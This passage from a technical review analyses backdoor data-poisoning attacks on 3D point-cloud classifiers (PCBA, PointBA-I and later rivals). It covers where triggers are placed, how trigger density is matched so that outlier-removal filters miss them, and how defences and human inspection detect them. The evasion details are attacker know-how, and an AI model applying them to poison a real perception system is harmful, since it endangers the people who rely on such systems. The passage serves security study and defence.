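To test whether location matters, Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks without optimising the cluster's location, all for the chair-to-toilet pair and the regular sphere of 32 points. For each attack, they drew a random direction from the origin and placed the cluster at the distance that gave the same mean distance to the chairs as the optimised location. Distance alone therefore cannot explain a difference in results between the random and optimised locations.

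All 50 attacks had lower success rates than the one using the optimised location. The best reached 91.0%, compared with 94.0% for the optimised attack, and some were low enough that Xiang and colleagues call those attacks unreliable.

The 3-percentage-point gap at the top amounts to about three test chairs and could be due to chance. The ranking is more convincing, because an optimised location that was no better than a random one would have only about a 2% chance of coming first out of 51. The other three arrangements of points also reached 93.0% or 94.0% on PointNet at the optimised location, so the high result was not a single lucky training run.

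The search probably helps mainly by avoiding bad locations, since some random ones work nearly as well as the one it finds. Avoiding bad locations matters to an attacker who contributes poisoned data once and can't watch the victim train. Such an attacker might also poison their own small dataset and train networks on it to measure how well they learn a trigger at each location, instead of predicting this from a clean surrogate. Xiang and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

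The control covers one class pair, one arrangement of points and apparently only one network, since 94.0% is the PointNet result. On DGCNN, the same cluster at the optimised location reached only 91.0%.

Locations at the same distance from the chairs can still differ in how often other classes have points there. A spot in front of a chair's back may be empty in most chairs but contain points in many sofas or plants, so the network would have correctly labelled clean examples with points where the trigger sits. A spot above and behind the chair might be empty in almost every class. The optimised location could have done better because it was unusually empty rather than because it made chairs look like toilets. Comparing the 50 success rates with the surrogate's target probability at each location, and with the number of clean clouds that have points there, would help separate these explanations.

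### How strong should the push be?

Xiang and colleagues also varied $\epsilon$ on the chair-to-toilet pair, this time placing points at random inside a ball. They tried 0.005, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and for each value ran the search from 500 random starts to get close to the best location.

A larger $\epsilon$ moved the cluster farther from the chairs. The true optimum can't move closer as $\epsilon$ grows, because every location that raises the mean probability by at least 0.2 also raises it by at least 0.1, so a stricter requirement only removes candidates. Xiang and colleagues contrast this with images, where a small change shared by a whole group can make a classifier mislabel the group. With point clouds, even a moderately large $\epsilon$ may be achievable only far from the object.

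The attack's success rate generally rose with $\epsilon$, but it was already 89% at $\epsilon = 0.005$, where the cluster sits very close to the chair, and it was no lower at any other value. If the test set holds 100 chairs, the 95% confidence interval for 89% is about 81% to 94%, so part of the trend could be noise.

Xiang and colleagues see the trend as support for their intuition that a stronger push makes the backdoor easier to learn. However, distance increased along with the push. A more distant cluster also stands out more and is less likely to overlap with other objects, and either effect could help the network learn it. Distance from the chairs isn't the whole explanation, because locations at the same distance had very different success rates in the random-location experiment.

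Relaxing the requirement by a factor of 40, from 0.2 to 0.005, did not make the attack unreliable. This may be because the search mainly has to find a place where an added point has some effect, and the size of that effect on a clean network matters less. That explanation would fit the role of critical points in PointNet, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### What does distance cost the attacker?

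A distant cluster looks like a separate object, which makes a poisoned cloud easier to spot. The cluster may also fall outside the bounding box when a system crops the object from a street scene, and the KITTI tests couldn't show this problem. Xiang and colleagues chose 0.02 as a compromise and note that even this value leaves a moderate gap between the cluster and the object.

A cluster beyond the object's edge could cause another problem if a system scales each cloud to a standard size after the scan, because the scaling would shrink the object. For example, if the object has a radius of 1 and the cluster reaches 1.25 from the same centre, scaling the whole cloud back to a radius of 1 would shrink the object to 80% of its usual size. The classifier would then have to handle a smaller object as well as the cluster.

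### A fixed corner also works

PointBA-I avoids the rescaling problem. Its sphere has a radius of 0.05 and is centred at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), so it touches three faces of the cube that encloses each cloud and is as close to the corner as it can be without extending beyond the cube. The position is the same for every target class and object.

The attack still succeeded at least 95.8% of the time in the main experiments and in the tests with each ModelNet10 class as the target. These are averages over many source classes, so the corner could still work badly for one of them. On ModelNet40, however, the target is "toilet", as in Xiang and colleagues' control, and the attack on PointNet succeeded 99.3% of the time, failing on about 17 of 2,468 test clouds. Even if all 17 were chairs, the trigger would still make PointNet classify about 83 of the 100 test chairs as toilets. So an unoptimised corner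 can work well for the same source and target that gave some unreliable results at random locations.

The sphere doesn't have to stay in the same place either. Li and colleagues tested a variable trigger, drawing each coordinate of its shift from $\mathcal{U}(-\lambda_\beta, \lambda_\beta)$. PointBA-I tolerated these random shifts as well as changes in size, but the success rate of the clean-label attack, PointCBA, fell to as low as 19.9% as the shifts grew. A consistent location seems to matter more when the network can fit the training labels without the trigger, as it can when the labels are correct.

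In the appendix by Li and colleagues, training with random rotations weakened PointBA-I more than any other augmentation did. These rotations also move the trigger. A rotation of up to 30° about a vertical axis would move the sphere's centre by at most 0.04 if the axis passed through the origin of the coordinates, but by up to 0.33 if it passed through the centre of the cube.

### Moving the trigger only at test time

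A sphere trigger that tolerates random shifts during training may still fail if the attacker moves it too far at test time. Shan and colleagues tested this by training PointNet on ModelNet10 with 2% of the training set poisoned and the sphere always at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The trigger worked almost every time there. When they moved the same sphere to six other positions in the test clouds, the success rate tended to fall with distance from the training position. They report that it was down to 5% at a distance of about 0.26.

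The paper's distances don't match its coordinates, however. It lists (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) as 0.26 from the training position, but the distance is $0.2\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$. All six listed distances are too short in the same way, as if each belonged to the next position in a series. The 5% level may therefore correspond to 0.35 instead of 0.26. For a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall who fills the height of the cube, these distances would be about 62 and 47 centimetres.

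All six positions also lie on the line from the training position through the centre of the cube, so moving the sphere away from the training position generally moves it towards or into the object, where its points are less likely to be critical. Moving the sphere the same distance along an edge of the cube would show how much of the drop comes from the change of position itself.

This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' random shifts, because their poisoned training clouds had spheres in many positions, while Shan and colleagues' had them in only one. A network probably learns to respond to spheres in roughly the region that the poisoned data covers. An attacker who expects to place a real ball imprecisely should therefore vary the sphere's position in training, at least when the attack uses false labels.

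### Why does PointBA-I not need the search?

The two attacks differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues' corner may happen to be a good location, as some of the 50 random ones were. Their attack still shows that an attacker can succeed without the optimisation that Xiang and colleagues call necessary.

A network can learn a trigger in an awkward place without hundreds of poisoned clouds. PointBA-I has 492 poisoned clouds on ModelNet40 and PCBA has 15, which could explain why the corner works for PointBA-I. But when Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate, success stayed above 90%. Shan and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with spheres at four unoptimised positions near the corners and edges of the cube, each with its own target class and only about 25 poisoned ModelNet40 clouds. The success rates ranged from 90.5% to 99.2% on PointNet,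 91.8% to 97.6% on PointNet++, and 93.5% to 99.6% on DGCNN.

These rates may be slightly too high, because Shan and colleagues chose the version of each network with the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. In one example on ModelNet10, choosing by clean accuracy alone would have lowered the success rate from 95.6% to 94.2%.

Location may matter more when the attacker can poison only a few samples. At a total poisoning rate of 0.3%, or about seven clouds per position on ModelNet40, Shan and colleagues report average success rates above 50% in the hardest settings. PCBA exceeded 80% with eight clouds at an optimised location. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute that gap to location, but an attacker with few samples has more reason to search for a good one. A direct test would take one of the random locations where PCBA failed and add more poisoned chairs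 until the attack worked or no chairs were left.

Drawing poisoned clouds from many classes could also make the search unnecessary, because the sphere is then the only feature they share. PCBA's poisoned clouds also share the shape of a chair. Neither group compared one source class with many with the location and number of poisoned samples held fixed. Shan and colleagues' poisoned clouds also came from many classes, so their results do not rule out this explanation.

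The corner might also work because clean objects seldom have points there. Max pooling makes this plausible, since a network can give an empty region a high feature value without changing its clean predictions. Shan and colleagues' four positions, all close to the boundary of the cube, also fit this idea. But the corner is not always empty, because some objects, such as a night stand or a dresser, can fill most of their bounding box. If 1,024 points covered the surface of a full cube evenly, about five of them would fall within the small corner region that encloses the sphere. Those points would lie on the faces of the cube, whereas most of the trigger's points lie slightly inside, so a network could still tell them apart, but the trigger would be less distinct than in empty space.

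Li and colleagues' random shifts only partially test this explanation, because a slightly shifted sphere may still be in a mostly empty region. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would keep the poisoned samples and their source classes fixed, put the same cluster in places that clean objects occupy more or less often, and compare success rates.

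## Does matching the object's point density hide the cluster from filters?

A well-placed trigger still fails if a filter deletes its points before they reach the network. With one common filter, PCBA's success rate for the sofa-to-monitor pair falls from 95% to 2% when the attacker uses a sphere of fixed size, but stays at 90% when the sphere's size is fitted to the spacing of the sofa's points.

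### How outlier removal works

Raw scans contain stray points, and engineers often clean them up with statistical outlier removal (SOR). Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, turned this filter into a defence against adversarial examples, whose added or shifted points tend to lie off the object's surface. For each point $\mathbf{x}_i$, the filter computes the kNN distance, which is the mean distance to the point's $k$ nearest neighbours:

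$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\mathbf{x}_j \in \mathrm{knn}(\mathbf{x}_i,k)} \|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|_2$$

A small $d_i$ means that the point sits in a crowded area. The filter then takes the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances over the whole cloud. The version that Xiang and colleagues used against PCBA has $k=2$ and deletes every point with

$$|d_i-\bar d| > 1.1\,\sigma$$

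The filter therefore removes points that are too crowded or too isolated. Xiang and colleagues took it from Zhou and colleagues, whose text describes limits on both sides of the mean, but whose formula and algorithm delete only the isolated points, those with $d_i \ge \bar d + 1.1\sigma$. The difference matters for a backdoor because the one-sided version would not remove a very tight ball of points.

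Filtering also removes points that belong to the object. If the kNN distances followed a bell curve, the two-sided version would remove about 27% of an ordinary cloud and the one-sided version about 14%. Zhou and colleagues found that their filter lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds from 88.3% to 86.5%, a larger drop than any PCBA attack caused on that dataset.

This kind of filter has more trouble removing clusters than single stray points. When Zhou and colleagues attacked PointNet with three adversarial clusters per cloud, its accuracy was 0.7%. Deleting 500 random points restored it to 92.0%, while their full defence, which combines outlier removal with a network that fills in new points, reached only 87.6%. Random deletion is much less useful against PCBA because the victim models learn the trigger from randomly sampled clouds.

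### Too tight and too loose

A small example shows how a cluster's spacing determines whether a filter removes it. Suppose an object has 96 points, half with a kNN distance of 0.03 and half with 0.05. The attacker adds four points at the corners of a square, far enough from the object that their nearest neighbours are each other. With $k=2$, each corner's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners, so its kNN distance equals the side of the square.

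| Side of the square | Mean $\bar d$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Distances the filter keeps | Trigger points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0388 | 0.0114 | 0.026–0.051 | deleted as too dense |
| 0.04 | 0.0400 | 0.0098 | 0.029–0.051 | kept |
| 0.10 | 0.0424 | 0.0153 | 0.026–0.059 | deleted as too sparse |

All 96 object points survive in each case. The one-sided filter would delete only the largest square.

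A cluster floating in empty space can pass the filter if its points are about as far apart as the object's points are, because the filter doesn't measure the cluster's distance from the object.

### Fitting the cluster to the object

PCBA uses this weakness. For each cloud $\mathbf{X}$, the attacker computes the median kNN distance $D(\mathbf{X})$, this time with $k=4$, and then looks for the radius $R$ that brings the trigger points closest to it:

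$$\min_{R>0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname*{median}_{i=1,\dots,n'} \big|D(\mathbf{X}) - d_i(\mathbf{U})\big|\Big]$$

$\mathbf{U}$ is the cluster of $n'$ points before the attacker moves it into place, and $d_i(\mathbf{U})$ is the kNN distance of its $i$-th point, counting only neighbours within the cluster. The expectation is over the random positions of the points. Xiang and colleagues choose the radius by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best. They use medians because a few stray points hardly change a median.

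For points spread over a surface, matching the spacing roughly means giving each point the same area. If the object has $n$ points and a surface area $A$, this gives

$$\frac{4\pi R^2}{n'} \approx \frac{A}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \approx \sqrt{\frac{n' A}{4\pi n}}$$

Matching the object's point density to evade the filter can make the trigger larger and so easier for a person to notice. A cube that just fits inside the sphere of radius 1 has a surface area of 8. If the cube has 2,048 points, a spherical trigger with 32 points matches its density at a radius of about 0.10. For a slimmer object with an area of 2, the matching radius is about 0.05. Xiang and colleagues use a radius of 0.04 for every object, without matching density, so the matched trigger on the cube is 2.5 times as wide as theirs.

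Random sampling should roughly preserve the density match, because it thins the cluster and the object by the same share. The attacker also doesn't need to know the filter's exact setting, since Xiang and colleagues matched the distances with $k=4$ and tested against a filter that used $k=2$.

An attacker who uses a real ball may not need to adjust its point density. A scanner measures at a steady rate, so Xiang and colleagues expect it to record a ball beside a pedestrian at about the same density as the pedestrian. The attacker would only have to choose a ball large enough to collect sufficient points. Xiang and colleagues didn't test this with a scanner.

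### What the filter does to PCBA

Xiang and colleagues applied the two-sided filter to the test clouds of all 36 attacks, but not to the training data. The table gives the success rates on PointNet in percent. The first column of figures shows the unmatched sphere without the filter, for comparison, and the other four show attacks with it.

| Source → target | Unmatched sphere, no filter | Unmatched sphere | Matched sphere | Matched ball | Matched half sphere |
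|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair → toilet | 94.0 | 49.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 81.0 |
| vase → curtain | 93.0 | 9.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 87.0 |
| laptop → chair | 95.0 | 51.0 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| night stand → table | 91.9 | 8.1 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 81.4 |
| sofa → monitor | 95.0 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 |
| cone → lamp | 95.0 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| airplane → wardrobe | 94.0 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
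| human → vehicle (KITTI) | 96.4 | 97.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 92.4 |
| vehicle → human (KITTI) | 89.1 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 |

On ModelNet40, the unmatched sphere's average success rate falls from 94% to 31%. The matched sphere and ball lose 1 to 2 percentage points on average. The half sphere loses about 9, perhaps because the points along its rim have neighbours on only one side, which makes their spacing less regular. The lowest success rate across the three matched arrangements is 81%.

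The unmatched sphere does worst on sofas, night stands and vases, and best on airplanes. We would expect this if the sphere is too dense, because a bulky object spreads its points over a larger surface, making a ball of fixed size denser by comparison. For the cube from the radius estimate, with 1,024 points scattered at random over its surface, the mean kNN distance for $k=2$ is about 0.055, and the filter deletes points with distances below about 0.031. In the complete unmatched sphere, the distances are 0.012 near the poles and 0.028 on the middle rings, so every trigger point falls below the threshold. Random sampling widens some of these gaps, which may be why a few attacks on night stands still succeed.

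The unmatched sphere has similar success rates on the other two networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN: 50% and 49% for chairs, 9% on both for vases, and 1% and 2% for sofas. This suggests that success depends mainly on whether the filter leaves any trigger points in the cloud, and hardly at all on the network. With a matched cluster, the lowest success rate on both networks is 80%, in each case for the half sphere (vase to curtain on PointNet++ and sofa to monitor on DGCNN).

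To be useful, a filter has to delete nearly the whole cluster, because very few surviving points are enough to trigger the backdoor. If about 16 trigger points remained after sampling and the filter independently caught each with a probability of 95%, at least one would get through in 56% of clouds. The evenly spaced sphere is unusually easy to remove completely because its points have nearly the same kNN distances, so the filter tends to remove either all of them or none.

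This also means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of matching. The unmatched sphere differs from the matched one in both its fixed radius and its regular spacing. A sphere with random points and a fixed radius of 0.04 might have lost fewer successes, because some of its points would have ordinary distances by chance. Matching probably explains most of the difference on sofas and night stands, where the fixed sphere is far too dense, but this control would show how much.

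### Why does the unmatched sphere survive on KITTI?

On KITTI, the filter barely affects even the unmatched sphere, which keeps success rates of 97.0% and 87.9% on PointNet. The sparser clouds, with only 128 points reaching the network, can't alone explain this, because a small sphere should look more crowded when the points around it are farther apart.

A more likely explanation is that the distances in a street scan vary more. The filter's lower limit, $\bar d - 1.1\sigma$, is negative whenever $\sigma$ exceeds about 91% of the mean, and then no distance can fall below it. A few isolated points at the edge of a pedestrian could raise $\sigma$ that far. The cluster, which makes up about 11% of a KITTI cloud, also lowers the limit because its short distances reduce the mean and increase $\sigma$. The distances for individual clouds would settle the question, but Xiang and colleagues don't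 report them.

### Why five points are no longer enough

With the filter on, the matched-ball attacks on chairs, vases and laptops needed at least 15 inserted points, instead of five, to keep their success rate above 80%. With five points, they failed about half the time.

The number of neighbours explains the failures. With $k=2$, a trigger point needs two other trigger points nearby to have an ordinary kNN distance. If only two trigger points remain after sampling, each has the other as one neighbour and a point on the object as the second. If these neighbours are 0.05 and 0.30 away, the kNN distance is their mean, 0.175. That is more than three times the average in the cube example, so the filter deletes both points as too sparse.

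A cluster of $m$ points therefore needs at least three survivors. When the trainer keeps half of the points, the probability of having fewer is

$$P(\text{fewer than 3}) \approx \frac{1 + m + \tfrac{1}{2}m(m-1)}{2^m}$$

The three terms in the numerator count the ways to keep zero, one or two points. The probability is $(1+5+10)/32 = 50\%$ for $m=5$, 5.5% for $m=10$, and about 0.4% for $m=15$.

The rule of three doesn't fully explain the success rates. A 5.5% loss would leave ten-point clusters with a success rate close to 90%, but Xiang and colleagues claim rates above 80% for all three attacks only with 15 or more points. The filter probably also removes some clusters with three or more surviving points, since a few random points can easily be too close together or too far apart.

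### PointBA-I and the choice of $k$

PointBA-I's sphere has a fixed size and isn't fitted to the objects, but Li and colleagues found that it withstood outlier removal. They applied the filter while training PointNet++ on ModelNet10, with the same factor of 1.1 and three values of $k$.

| Filter | PointBA-I | PointCBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 53.8% |
| $k=2$ | 98.4% | 51.9% |
| $k=10$ | 96.9% | 49.7% |
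| $k=20$ | 91.2% | 41.1% |

At $k=2$, the filter had no clear effect. But by the area-per-point estimate, PointBA-I's sphere is about 5.6 times as dense as a box that fills the cube, only slightly below the 6.2 times for PCBA's unmatched sphere on a box. The most likely reason for the different outcomes is the filter itself. Li and colleagues followed Zhou and colleagues' settings but don't say which version of the filter they ran. If they also used that paper's formula, their filter deleted only sparse points and could not remove a dense sphere.

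Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to the size of the trigger. Each point in the sphere has about 29 others around it, so its nearest neighbours can all belong to the sphere at $k=2$, $k=10$ and even $k=20$. This may be why the success rate falls by only 6 percentage points at $k=20$. At $k=30$, at least one neighbour has to come from the object.

Once $k$ exceeds the number of other points in the trigger, a trigger point's kNN distance should rise quickly, because some of its neighbours must then be on the object. Points on a sphere of radius 0.05 are on average 0.067 apart. If the nearest part of the object is 0.4 away and $k=40$, a trigger point has 29 neighbours at an average distance of 0.067 and 11 at 0.4 or more, which gives a kNN distance of at least 0.158, compared with about 0.056 at $k=20$. For an object with a surface area of 2, the average kNN distance would rise only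 from about 0.08 to 0.11 over the same range, so the trigger would go from slightly denser than the object to clearly sparser. Li and colleagues stopped at $k=20$, before the filter should start to work well.

The same reasoning applies to PCBA. Only about 16 of its 32 points reach the network, and fewer than 21 would survive the sampling in about 94% of ModelNet40 clouds. With $k=20$, nearly every trigger point would therefore have some neighbours on the object, whatever the cluster's radius. Matching density at $k=4$ thus doesn't ensure that the cluster evades filters with a much larger $k$, and Xiang and colleagues tested only $k=2$. An attacker could add more points, but keeping the density matched would then require a bigger ball. A filter with a large $k$ may also delete small real parts of an object, such as a thin handle. Li and colleagues report no clean accuracy for their filtered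 networks, so the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

### Inspecting the training data

A trainer can also search for the poisoned clouds themselves by looking for false labels, which density matching does not hide. Li and colleagues' shape-descriptor filter works this way. A chair labeled "table" has the wrong shape for its label with or without the inserted ball.

The filter removed up to 82% of PointBA-I's poisoned clouds but also discarded harmless clouds amounting to up to 24% of the dataset. In a ModelNet10 training set of 3,991 clouds with 5% poisoned, those maximum rates would remove about 163 of the 199 poisoned clouds and about 958 clean ones. The remaining 36 or so poisoned clouds would make up 1.3% of the filtered set. That may well be enough for the attack to work, since Shan and colleagues' similar sphere succeeded almost every time with 1% of the data poisoned. Li and colleagues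 don't report the attack's success rate after filtering.

Such a filter might weaken PCBA more because PCBA poisons so few samples. If the filter caught 82% of its 15 poisoned chairs, about three would remain, fewer than the eight with which the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Neither group tested this. ModelNet40's larger number of classes could also make the shape descriptors less reliable, so the filter would remove more clean clouds.

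Defences for image classifiers often look for poisoned samples in the network's hidden features, assuming that these samples form a separate group within the target class. Xiang and colleagues consider such defences ineffective against PCBA, but they give little evidence. Their only example is one PointNet whose last hidden layer did not separate poisoned chairs from real toilets. The published plot of that layer is two-dimensional, and groups that overlap in it can still be separate in the full feature space.

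Other defences need no training data. Xiang and colleagues' reverse-engineering test detected eight of nine networks poisoned by PCBA, with no false alarms. *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's predictions after deleting the points in different eighths of the space around the object.

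## What do later comparisons find about success and visibility?

Researchers who design new triggers for point clouds usually test PointBA-I alongside their own attack. Four such groups tried it on 53 combinations of network and dataset, and it succeeded at least 93% of the time on each. But people spot the inserted ball easily, and some of the groups find that an outlier filter stops the attack almost completely, which seems to contradict the 2021 papers.

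Five papers supply the figures, and each proposes a rival trigger:

- *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) spreads an object's points more evenly over its surface.
- Feng and colleagues, in 2025, alter the fine detail of small, intricate patches of the surface.
- Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds through Additional Point Features*, shift the extra values stored with each point, such as the strength of the laser's reflection.
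- Bian, Tian and Liu (2024), in *iBA*, run the cloud through a network that rebuilds it imperfectly, and use the errors as the trigger.
- Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, bend the object with many small local rotations and scalings.

Each of the five papers proposes its own attack, which looks better against a weak baseline. The high success rates they report for PointBA-I are more believable because they make the new attacks look less impressive. Their choices of filter and visibility test call for more caution, because those choices could favor the new attacks.

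The table shows how PointBA-I was run in each paper. The results are for PointNet++ on ModelNet40 unless a cell lists another network or dataset. The accuracies in brackets are for the same network without poisoning.

| | *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* | Feng and colleagues | Ning and colleagues | Bian and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | — | 10% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
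| Centre of the sphere, each coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 | — | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| Radius | 0.05 | 0.05 | — | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Share of points | — | 3% | — | 2% | 1% |
| Success rate | — | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | — | 90.4% (90.8%) | 91.8% (92.3%) | 91.3% (91.4%) | 89.6% (91.5%) |
| Success rate with a filter | 50.5% (DGCNN) | about 76% | 0.03% (PointNet, KITTI) | 0.0% (DGCNN, ModelNet10) | 17.2% (ModelNet10) |
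| Chamfer distance × 100 | 0.49 | 0.41 | — | 0.41 | 1.14 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.11 | — | — | 0.47 | — |
| Human study | picked as best in 5.4% of answers | — | — | — | 4.9 out of 5 for "modified" |

### Success on older and newer networks

Newer architectures are also vulnerable. Feng and colleagues attacked PointNeXt, an updated PointNet++ with better training and scaling, and the trigger worked on 95.8% of ModelNet40 clouds and 99.5% of ShapeNetPart clouds. Ning and colleagues tested two transformers, PCT and Point Transformer, which use attention to set how much each point draws on the others. Both assigned 99.8% of the triggered ModelNet40 clouds to the target class. Bian and colleagues measured a 100% success rate on PCT for all three of their datasets.

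These tests all used PointBA-I, whose attacker poisons hundreds of clouds from many classes, so they don't show whether 15 poisoned chairs would be enough to backdoor a transformer. Of the five papers, only *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* uses PCBA as a baseline.

The lowest of the 53 success rates is 93.1%, for PointCNN on KITTI. A clean PointNet is only 86.7% accurate on Ning and colleagues' version of KITTI, so that version seems harder than Xiang and colleagues' two-class one. The backdoored PointNet still assigned 99.9% of triggered clouds to the target class.

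Bian and colleagues needed to poison the least data, 2% of the training set (about 197 clouds on ModelNet40), to reach success rates of at least 99.8% on five networks. Li and colleagues' original success rates may have been inflated, because their definition could include objects already in the target class. Gao and colleagues counted only objects from other classes and still measured at least 99.4%.

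Clean accuracy mostly stays within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's. Gao and colleagues report the largest drops, with PointNet falling from 89.1% to 86.4% on ModelNet40. Their high poisoning rate can't fully explain these drops, because Feng and colleagues used the same rate and accuracy rose on two of their four networks.

### What the distance scores measure

Most of these papers measure visibility by the distance between the original cloud $\mathbf{X}$ and the poisoned cloud $\mathbf{X}'$. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) describes the two common scores simply: the Chamfer distance measures the average displacement, and the Hausdorff distance the largest. A common form of the Chamfer distance is

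$$D_C = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{X}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathbf{X}}\min_{\mathbf{x}'\in\mathbf{X}'}\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|\mathbf{X}'|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}'\in\mathbf{X}'}\min_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathbf{X}}\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2$$

Each point looks for its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, and the score averages the squared distances in both directions. The Hausdorff distance keeps only the largest of the distances, without squaring it:

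$$D_H = \max\Big\{\max_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathbf{X}}\min_{\mathbf{x}'\in\mathbf{X}'}\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\|_2,\;\; \max_{\mathbf{x}'\in\mathbf{X}'}\min_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathbf{X}}\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|_2\Big\}$$

Suppose an object has 980 points. One attacker adds a ball of 20 points, each 0.4 away from the object. Another moves every point of the object by 0.05, and each moved point is still closer to its old position than to any other original point.

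| Change | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of 20 points, 0.4 away | 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032 | 0.40 |
| Every point moved by 0.05 | 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.0050 | 0.05 |

The ball looks better on the Chamfer distance because 98% of the points haven't moved and contribute zeros that lower the average. But it looks eight times worse on the Hausdorff distance, which depends only on the most distant point.

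Bian and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. On ModelNet40, their ball has a slightly lower Chamfer distance than Gao and colleagues' deformation (0.0041 against 0.0047), but its Hausdorff distance is more than three times as large (0.47 against 0.14). The ball's two scores are consistent, since 2% of the points at a distance of 0.47 would give a Chamfer distance of about 0.0044.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the Chamfer distance that PointBA-I is much easier to detect than their own attack, whose distance on ModelNet40 is about a quarter as large. However, PointBA-I's ball has a smaller distance on that dataset than a 10° rotation, and a far smaller one than Gao and colleagues' deformation, although Feng and colleagues describe both as natural-looking. If Chamfer distance measured visibility well, the ball should have had the largest distance of the four.

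*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports similar distances for the two cluster attacks. PCBA has a Chamfer distance of 0.0046 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.106, compared with 0.0049 and 0.112 for PointBA-I. The paper's own attack has a slightly lower Chamfer distance, 0.0040, and a much lower Hausdorff distance, 0.024.

Ning and colleagues use a third score, the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least change needed to turn one set of points into the other. Their trigger moves no points, yet at full strength it scores 2.92 on ModelNet10, about three times the ball's 0.94. The score presumably counts changes in the extra values as well as in position. A weaker version of their trigger scores 0.73.

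None of these scores measures what the added points look like. Twenty points packed into a ball would score the same as twenty scattered around the object at the same distance, although only the ball would look like a separate object.

### Do the papers put the ball in the same place?

Li and colleagues centred their sphere at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), while Feng and colleagues and *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* use (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The coordinates alone don't show whether the positions differ, because the same coordinates can be a corner in one system and the middle of the object in another.

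Li and colleagues place their sphere in a corner of a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. Bian and colleagues' coordinates run from −1 to 1, so their cube is twice as wide. Their sphere also has twice the radius, so it is the same size relative to the cube, and it sits in the same corner, at (−0.9, −0.9, −0.9).

Gao and colleagues kept the original numbers but report scaling the clouds to fit a unit ball. If that ball is centred on the origin, as is usual with PointNet, the trigger would be only 0.09 from the centre of the object. But they describe the trigger as near the object, and for 1% of the points to produce their Chamfer distance of 0.0114, those points would have to be more than 1 unit from the object on average. Some part of the published description must be inaccurate.

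*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* rescales its clouds to a "unit cube". Its sphere is at the exact centre if the cube runs from 0 to 1, but on a corner if the cube runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The Hausdorff distance suggests the centre. Bian and colleagues' corner sphere has a distance of 0.47, or 0.24 when their cube is rescaled to a width of 1, and the 2026 paper's sphere has less than half of that rescaled distance. Both papers also measured Gao and colleagues' deformation trigger, and its similar rescaled distances, 0.07 in one paper and 0.09 in the other, support the comparison.

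Feng and colleagues don't give the range of their coordinates. In a unit ball around the origin, their sphere would be 0.87 from the centre, close to the edge.

Feng and colleagues' success rates are about as high as those in the other papers, so the later papers did not make PointBA-I much less effective by moving the sphere. The position may still affect how well the filters work, because some of them have more difficulty isolating a sphere close to the object.

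### What do people notice?

Gao and colleagues showed 20 people a mixture of clean and poisoned clouds and asked how likely it was that some had been modified, on a scale from 1 to 5. The inserted ball scored 4.8 on ModelNet10 and 4.9 on ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart. Rotated objects scored between 1.7 and 2.8, and Gao and colleagues' own deformation scored between 1.4 and 2.4. The ball had only about 10 points, so even a small cluster is noticeable.

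This is the most direct evidence that people can see the trigger, but the participants knew they were looking for changes. Someone training a classifier on 10,000 clouds may never look at most of them. The study also reports no score for a set of entirely clean clouds, which would show how often people suspect a change that isn't there.

In the larger study in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, participants answered ten questions, each time picking the best-looking of four point clouds of the same kind of object. They chose PointBA-I in 19 of the 352 answers where it was an option, or 5.4%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

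However, participants picked the unaltered clouds in only 19.3% of the answers where those were an option, and the paper's own attack in 80.6%. An attack can't be less noticeable than no attack, so participants probably preferred its evenly spread points. The study measures how attractive a cloud looks, and a low score for the ball doesn't show that anyone recognised it as a trigger. Gao and colleagues' deformation scored slightly lower than the ball, at 4.3%, although participants in their own study had found it much harder to notice.

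Software can find the inserted ball of points too. Feng and colleagues marked the 40 points that most influenced a backdoored network's decision, and Bian and colleagues marked the most influential 2%. In both papers' pictures, the marks fall on the ball. Ning and colleagues tested STRIP, a method that overlays a suspicious cloud with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It separated PointBA-I's clouds from clean ones because the ball still determined the prediction after the overlay.

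Bian and colleagues also ran PointCRT, a detector built for point-cloud backdoors. It detected PointBA-I with an area under the ROC curve of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The defender in this test already knows how the attacker inserts the trigger and can make training examples with it, so the result would be worse against an unknown attack.

### Why do the papers disagree about outlier removal?

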